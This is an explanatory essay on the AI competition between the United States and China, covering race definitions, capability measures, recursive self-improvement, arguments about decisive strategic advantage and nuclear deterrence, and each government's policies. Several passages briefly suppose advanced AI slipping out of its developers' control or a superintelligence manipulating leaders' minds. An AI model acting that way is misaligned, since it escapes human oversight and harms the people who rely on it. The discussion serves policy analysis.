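# The race between governments to build, control and weaponise advanced AI

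## What is an AI race between governments?

An AI race between governments is a competition in which each state speeds up its AI programme, by spending more or skipping precautions, because it fears that another will get ahead. A government that funds AI research to improve its hospitals, rather than to keep up with a rival, is not racing. The United States and China are the main competitors, since their companies build most of the leading systems.

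People disagree about how far such a race exists. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe it as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States, and they judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The question is difficult partly because people use the vocabulary loosely and the US government changed it in September 2026.

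### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry. Frontier models in late November 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Models lose this status as more capable ones are released, as GPT-4 has since 2023.

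Compute is the processing power needed to train and run an AI model, and it depends on advanced chips. To train a frontier model, a company may run tens of thousands of specialised processors, typically Nvidia's, for weeks or months. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", which determine how it responds. Many developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

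Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. An AGI could work as an accountant this year and a patent lawyer the next, learning each job as a capable person would. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might, for instance, solve in a month problems that a whole scientific field had worked on for decades. Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice, though they call it only a theoretical possibility for now. There is less agreement about whether AGI is still theoretical. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have since moved much closer, and a few researchers hold that AGI is already here.

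A technology is dual-use when it has both civil and military uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. Weaponising a model means using it to plan, direct or carry out attacks, or to make the means of attack. An air force weaponises a model by having it propose targets, and an intelligence agency weaponises the same model by having it write code to break into a computer system.

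### Three contests under one name

Officials who speak of "the AI race" may mean any of three contests, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another.

The word "race" most readily suggests a contest to build the most capable system. In the 2025 order that launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science, President Trump wrote that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in developing AI (text reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). If AGI or superintelligence would give its first owner a lasting lead, this contest has something like a finishing line, and coming second could be very damaging. Otherwise, a lead of a few months gives only a temporary advantage.

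Putting AI to use across the economy and the armed forces is a slower contest. It has no finishing line, and a country can do well with models slightly behind the best. In a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump took credit for speeding AI adoption "across government and industry". Sceptics of sudden AI-driven change put most weight on this contest. As Rendall and colleagues summarise their view, even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they alter an economy.

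Governments also compete to control the chips, electric power and skilled people that AI requires, and one state can gain simply by denying these to another. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push in Congress to put stricter export controls on AI chips into the year-end defence bill. Such controls are meant to make Chinese models worse or delay them, and do not directly improve American ones. The case for them depends on which of the other two contests is at issue, because a shortage of the best chips hampers the training of a frontier model more obviously than it hampers a factory that runs a small open-weight model on older hardware.

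The distinction also limits what one can infer from a government's conduct. If Rendall and colleagues are right, China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence, but it may still be competing hard to deploy AI or to make its own chips.

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up racing even when neither wants to dominate the other. In 1950, the American political scientist John Herz called this problem the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke them to respond.

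Suppose two states, A and B, both want peace. Hackers keep breaking into A's power stations, so A's government pays for a large data centre and a model that finds software flaws before the hackers do. B's intelligence service can see the building, the power lines and the chip orders, but not what the model is for. It knows that a model able to find flaws in A's software can also find them in B's. To be safe, B quickly builds its own data centre. A sees B hurrying, takes this as a sign of hostile intent, and brings forward its next model. Both governments have now spent a great deal and are more exposed to attack than when they began, although neither acted unreasonably given what it knew.

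The spiral requires that defensive preparations look much like offensive ones and that waiting seem dangerous. AI meets the first condition because it is dual use. For the second, Rendall and colleagues point to some writers' argument that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Even if that argument is wrong, waiting will seem dangerous if each government suspects the other of believing it.

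The example applies only if both states would settle for safety. If B seeks domination, A is right to be alarmed, and reassuring B will not ease the tension. Much of the disagreement over AI policy is about which of these two cases better fits the United States and China.

### How an AI race differs from a missile race

Governments learned much of what they know about managing such competition from the nuclear missile race, and those lessons apply imperfectly to AI. In a missile race, the state orders the weapon, owns it and decides when it has enough. Private companies build frontier AI models, largely with investors' money and for civilian customers, and they would keep competing even if both governments lost interest. A government that wants to speed up or slow down these companies has to work through contracts, subsidies, regulation and export rules.

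American and Soviet negotiators could agree on missile limits because each side's satellites could photograph the other's silos and count them. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI cannot be counted so easily, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and in the worst case go to war with each expecting to win. Rankings are unstable even for products on open sale. The commentator Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index when testers run it at its maximum setting, but that the top models tie at 62 points at a more reasonable setting. A foreign intelligence service trying to assess an unreleased model has a much harder task, because it lacks the full access that buyers have.

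Finally, a ballistic missile has no civilian use, whereas the AI model that drafts an insurer's letters can also summarise intercepted messages for an army, with little or no change. A cap on frontier models would therefore burden every business that uses them, while a cap on missiles has almost no effect on the civilian economy. This gives governments an economic reason to resist limits on AI, separate from any concern about defence.

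### A short chronology

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts for frontier AI to leading American developers, including Anthropic. In February 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic publicly disputed the limits the company set on military use of its models. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

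### "Super intelligence" in American official language

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what the old name suggested. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order in full, attributes the change to the White House's wish to improve the technology's poor public image.

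The definition clause gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, so a bank's credit-scoring program can qualify. In American official documents written after September 2026, "super intelligence" means AI of any kind, whereas in research "superintelligence", usually one word, means a system far beyond human ability that nobody is known to have built.

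A race to lead in AI is easy to confuse with a race to build superintelligence. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Under the order's definition, this is a statement about leading in AI, which American presidents have made for years. Someone who knew only the research literature would take it for a declared race to build machines that surpass humanity.

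The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), stresses that the order changes little in law, since it amends no statute, binds no private party and carries no penalty. Agencies need not rewrite older documents, so both the old and new terms will remain in use. Trump's own remarks have gone further. In October he posted that the White House considers people who say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), he wrote in late November that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. The term's meaning could still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new federal definition, though only Congress can change the one in statute.

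Some quotations refer to the Department of Defense as the "Department of War". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the department has used this as a secondary name since an order of September 2025.

### How capable the systems are

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model runs. METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, at 16 hours or more. This means the Mythos model had at least even odds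 of completing a software task that would take an expert two working days.

METR regarded estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because its tests included too few hard tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 took a human eight hours or longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but that the models performed less well on work that calls for judgement. The models were also asked to design new tests of AI, and produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

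Two critics question the time horizon as a measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks taking humans from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, he argues that horizons on real research work are far shorter, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His case rests on those two companies, with little, if any, data from Anthropic, which has not published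 comparable detail. It is still a strong reason not to assume that an AI with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of an employee's ordinary work.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 (Epoch, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*), and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026 (Epoch, *GPT-6 Astra*). The points have no meaning outside the index, but they can be used to compare the pace of progress, and Epoch finds that scores have risen faster since 2024 than before.

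Evidence also suggests that AI now speeds up its own development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the work, though with great uncertainty. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help other developers move faster.

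## Why do governments treat advanced AI as a strategic asset?

AI would interest governments even if it were only another useful technology, like the jet engine or the container ship. Some officials and their advisers also believe something stronger, that the first state to build a sufficiently capable system could gain a lasting hold over all the others. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, fits either view. The stronger belief rests on four premises:

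1. AI raises a state's economic and military power.
2. AI speeds up AI research, so capable systems help to build more capable ones.
3. A small lead may therefore grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.
4. It would be unsafe to trust a rival with such an advantage.

Anyone who accepts all four has reason to pay almost any price to get there first.

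### Bostrom's and Aschenbrenner's versions

The terms of this argument come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses his definition of a decisive strategic advantage, a set of advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom argued that whether one project gained such an advantage depended largely on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took days or weeks, the leading project would probably complete the transition before any other began it, even if the others were only a few months behind. If it took decades, several projects would make the transition at the same time, and none would necessarily get far ahead. In his account, the winner could be a state, a company or a small group.

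In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected superintelligence about one year after AGI because automated researchers would by then be doing the work. He thinks a lead of one to three years could then decide the military balance, and that a few months might be enough if AI advanced very rapidly.

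Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead in AI for safety as well as for power. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were under control, but he expects that it would rush ahead for fear of China if its lead were only two months.

### Does AI make a state more powerful?

Much of the writing on AI and national power assumes that AI can add to that power, which few people dispute. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, state this as an assumption of their model, in which a nation's power includes its diplomatic, informational, military and economic means. They compare AI to air power. A country that buys its fighter aircraft abroad can fly them, but it depends on the seller for the next generation, and a large fleet of old aircraft may lose to a small fleet of new ones. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and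 colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders and predicts that AI will reshape the balance of power. It examines how AI affects deterrence and the use of force, the resources that support a state, and how well a government understands and adapts to its surroundings. OpenAI sells to governments, so it has an interest in their believing this prediction.

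By 2026, AI's economic effect was still hard to find in company accounts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These are managers' impressions from a period in which the models changed a great deal, but they suggest that owning an impressive technology does not guarantee getting richer from it.

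In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the state that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy becomes the world's economic leader, whoever invented the technology. Before the First World War, Germany led in the chemical industry and in much of the underlying science, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across many American industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it was winning in memory chips and consumer electronics. Japan did not overtake them, and Ding attributes this to American firms using computers more widely and having more people trained to program them.

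If AI follows this pattern, a state gains a great deal from having competent users in its hospitals, factories and ministries, but little from being six months ahead at the frontier. Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe apply similar history to armed forces in a 2023 article. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that states could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

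Ding generalises from only a few industrial revolutions, and in all of them people had to learn to use the new machines. An AI system that could redesign a factory, retrain its staff and write its own manuals would remove some, but not all, of the delay on which his argument depends. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, points out in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND Corporation volume, that new technology also requires many people with conflicting preferences to change what they do each day. An army with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, for instance, must still be willing to reorganise around it.

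### Does AI speed up AI research?

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this help would be enough to keep progress accelerating even if a company hired nobody and bought no more chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their baseline model has two feedback loops. Past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are, and usually make them harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Meanwhile, better algorithms yield more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. The economists measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level), Ȧ for the rate at which researchers improve it, and C for the models' capability. Acceleration sustains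 itself when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, and the product is the strength of the loop through the AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first term is 0.4, a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.1%, and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 5%. The loop through the AI then contributes 0.5, for a total of 0.9. Progress continues, but its growth rate falls unless the company adds people or chips. If the total were 1.1, the growth rate would rise without more people or chips.

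Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect has been 9% since coding agents came into use. On these figures the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, although they think it has been getting stronger. In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

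The data behind such estimates come largely from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic. Its staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, and the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. All the productivity gains are self-reported, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. The code count is more reliable, but it also comes from the company, and discoveries may not increase in proportion to the amount of code merged.

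Researchers also spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run. By one estimate in the paper, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, faster programmers will help less than their productivity figures suggest, and the state with more chips will keep an advantage that better software cannot easily offset.

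Even a strong feedback loop does not necessarily produce a sudden leap. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each cycle of the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this.

A rival government would struggle to tell whether a developer's AI had begun runaway self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where it measures how many people each patient infects. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. In the paper's model, a developer can cross that threshold before any acceleration becomes visible, and progress can also be very fast below it. An intelligence agency therefore could not settle the question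 from a run of impressive releases or a calm year alone.

### Would a small lead grow, and would it last?

Faster progress can widen a lead in capability even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose state B is always six months behind state A. If models improve by 10 points a year on some capability scale, B trails by 5 points. If AI-assisted research raises the pace to 40 points a year, B trails by 20. If A's better models also speed up its research more than B's models speed up B's, the delay in months grows too. In theory, this is how a lead compounds, and a version of it works even when the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to sustain itself.

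A gap in AI capability between states need not become decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If no single step confers dominance, the leader must get far ahead and stay there while its rivals do everything they can to catch up.

Governments that are behind in AI have several ways to close the gap. Catching up usually takes fewer resources than leading, since the leader has already found out what works. A follower can also distil a rival's model, which means training its own model on answers it gets from the rival's through ordinary use. And a state can steal the model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, on which only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced government. Observers generally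 put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take far more than a few months of quick fixes. Sabotage could also shorten a rival's lead.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could infiltrate them easily. He feared that a government that stole an automated researcher and used it less cautiously might even overtake the country that built it.

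Stealing a model is a limited way to keep up, because the thief must still supply the chips to run it and the people to improve it. During very fast progress, a stolen model would also soon be outdated, so spies would have to break in repeatedly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI might help companies defend themselves more than it helps intruders, and they do not regard the risk of theft as conclusive proof that a lead would be lost. Still, anyone who assumes that a lead of some months would last long enough to matter needs strong reasons to think theft would not erase it.

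They add that AI gives a decisive advantage only if somebody controls it. A very rapid takeoff would extend the lead the most, but it would also leave the least time to ensure that control.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate a decisive lead. A coalition led by the United States, 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of a year or more could give as great a military advantage as the coalition had.

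Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons. China and Russia can destroy an attacker's cities without first beating its army. Superintelligence would give the United States dominance over them only if it took that ability away. Aschenbrenner thinks it probably could, using better sensors to find the quietest submarines and road-mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones to sabotage the warheads, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

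Fearon replies that the defender could counter each of these. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at about the same time, and the attacker could never test the whole operation beforehand. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work in only about 37% of attempts, and a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

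The defender can make an attack less likely to succeed by using decoys and by choosing routes and targets at random, since no intelligence can predict a random choice made in private. It can also disconnect its command systems from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now. Fearon even relays a suggestion that the nuclear powers could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

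He thinks a perfect missile shield would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and decoys multiply the objects the shield must track. Even if the shield worked, a state could deliver its bombs by undersea drone or smuggle them in beforehand, as traffickers do with drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

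Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree most about how much time a defender would have to respond. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken a deterrent whose owner did nothing, but he assumes that the owner will respond soon enough. If AI improved as fast as Aschenbrenner describes, a defence ministry might have months for work that normally takes years. But the attacker would also have to build large numbers of sensors, drones and interceptors, and many of the defender's measures use existing equipment. Fearon therefore has the stronger case if AI is somewhat better than people.

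Nobody can be so sure about superintelligence in the full sense. Rendall and colleagues compare speculation about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that we cannot reason about policy at all if we credit AI with any power that physics allows. He makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, and he has no defence to offer against it.

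Even without defeating a nuclear deterrent, AI could change the outcome of wars by giving one side a serious military advantage of a familiar kind. Fearon thinks that early users of AI might seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent values less than its own survival, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the first days of an attack on Taiwan.

### Would a rival abuse the advantage?

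Aschenbrenner says he does not know what China's leaders intend. He distrusts them because of their record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong, and because of what superintelligence would allow any dictator to do. Past dictatorships ended partly because soldiers and police could refuse orders. Robotic forces programmed to obey one man would remove that check, so his rule might never end.

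Both sides can reason this way. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, with the Communist Party ousted or the country no longer a great power. If Chinese leaders do expect this, assurances that America would use its dominance well are unlikely to comfort them. Each side's distrust then worsens the security dilemma, regardless of which government is less trustworthy.

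The claim that AI will confer overwhelming power may also weaken the case for racing to build it. Fearon argues that if AI really conferred godlike powers, racing to acquire them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

### What each view implies for policy

A government convinced by all four premises should try to develop advanced AI as fast as it can. It would give the leading laboratories more money, chips and electricity, remove rules that slow them, and try to hold back its rivals. Aschenbrenner would add much stricter security, which his argument requires because leaks from a country's laboratories would advance its rivals' programmes too.

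On Ding's view, the money would be better spent training large numbers of people to use AI competently and helping ordinary firms and public agencies adopt it. A country could tolerate being second to a new model, and could welcome cheap open-weight models even if they were made abroad. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that fears falling behind can protect itself by making its deterrent harder to destroy, and need not panic about who reaches AGI first.

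Those who expect theft and imitation to erase any lead would put protecting secrets ahead of speed, because gaining a few months at great expense is worth little if a rival can copy the result. Secrecy conflicts with broad adoption, which openness helps. The conflict is milder for models that companies rent out over the internet, since a shipyard or a hospital can use one without holding its weights. But a foreign laboratory can also rent the model and train its own on the answers.

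## Which governments are racing, and for what?

The US government says it is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. China's government also wants to lead, but its published plans are mostly about using AI across the economy and hardly mention AGI. Other governments are spending mainly so that nobody can deny them the technology, and few expect to catch up with either country. Governments can use official aims to promote themselves or to hide what they intend, so these aims are worth checking against what each government spends and does.

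### The United States

The most explicit American call for a race to AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024 the commission's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Its *Recommendations* propose that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the federal system for defence orders. A manufacturer of chips or electrical equipment would then have to serve the project before its other customers.

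The wartime Manhattan Project was a secret government enterprise with its own laboratories and factories, whereas the commission's version would mostly have paid private companies to go faster. The commission did not claim in its recommendation that China had a similar programme.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission can only advise Congress, and it has since emphasised other matters. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a single body to enforce export controls and sanctions. The topics of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include the "AI tech stack" (the layers of chips, data centres and software that AI needs) and China's use of data.

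The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The House Republican Policy Committee (2025) summarises the plan's aims as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security. The measures include removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction, discouraging states from passing their own AI laws, and having federal agencies, especially the Pentagon, buy more AI.

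A government can talk of an AI race without believing that AGI is near. According to Transformer, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, who led the Trump administration's AI policy, described winning as a contest for customers, in which the world "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Under President Biden, several senior officials feared that China would reach AGI first and gain lasting dominance, and they restricted chip sales to prevent it. Both administrations spoke of a race, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions about chips. Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that his government is not consistently racing.

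In Congress, both parties accept that the United States must stay ahead, but they disagree about what that requires. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Republicans warn against regulatory overreach, while Democrats argue that well-designed safeguards can help innovation.

Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 also invokes the Manhattan Project, but unlike the programme the commission wanted, it is about using AI for science. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), does not mention AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal datasets and the national laboratories' supercomputers on one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges,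 in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American research.

The order specifies no sum, and the work depends on funding from Congress. Federal spending on AI has been small compared with the industry's. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Washington competes mostly by removing obstacles for companies and controlling exports.

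Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 expressed a general aim of staying ahead. "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", he said in September, quoted by Rendall and colleagues. That month he and President Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. But Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences as they prepared for a dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's term for AI of any kind.

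### China

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 AI plan. In it, the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. It also wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. The policy's goals are for adoption, with AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government, and resembles the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015. According to Transformer, the policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent purposes are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population.

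The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in Transformer's translation, but sets no date and favours no method. The plan's term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that equals a person. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Officials who see AI this way have reason to care more about how many factories use it than about who trains the best model.

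Beijing's conduct mostly fits these texts. Transformer finds no concerted government effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. The state does, however, finance AI on a large scale. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's January 2025 announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in support over five years for companies in the AI supply chain. That sum covers robots and other applications as well as models, and much of it is loans.

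In August 2026 the US-China commission warned that China was treating data as a strategic national asset, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese outlet 观察者网 in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The commission argued that American developers had nearly exhausted the open internet, while China was collecting data from factories and businesses that can't be scraped from websites. Such data could give China an advantage in software for civil and military robots. Chinese companies have begun listing private datasets on exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. A year before the commission's warning, the White House's AI Action Plan had also called high-quality scientific data a "national strategic asset", as Hendrix (2025) notes in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*. Each government can therefore cite the other's data policy as evidence of a race.

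The motives behind China's open-weight models are harder to interpret. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report with the House select committee on China, calls their release a deliberate strategy, supported by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. A developer that lacks the chips to serve millions of customers can win users by letting them run its model on their own machines. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) places the growth of open Chinese AI in the context of American restrictions, which made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia made to comply with earlier export rules. Both explanations could be true, since a government can encourage what companies already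 want to do.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in his chapter "The most dangerous fiction" (2026) that China is not racing to achieve superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote him describing the story of such a race as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They reach a similar view, but only about what China says and does in public. They also observe that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

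The sceptics add that many people who promote the story gain from it. Transformer gives a series of examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2024 opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website.
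- Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. It reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.
- In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every policy it wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Self-interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Some people who stand to gain also sincerely believe in the race, as both Ó hÉigeartaigh's supporters and Transformer accept. Companies have used the race to argue for incompatible policies. Anthropic wants tight chip controls so that China does not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology widely. This suggests that calling the competition a "race" gives a government little help in choosing a policy.

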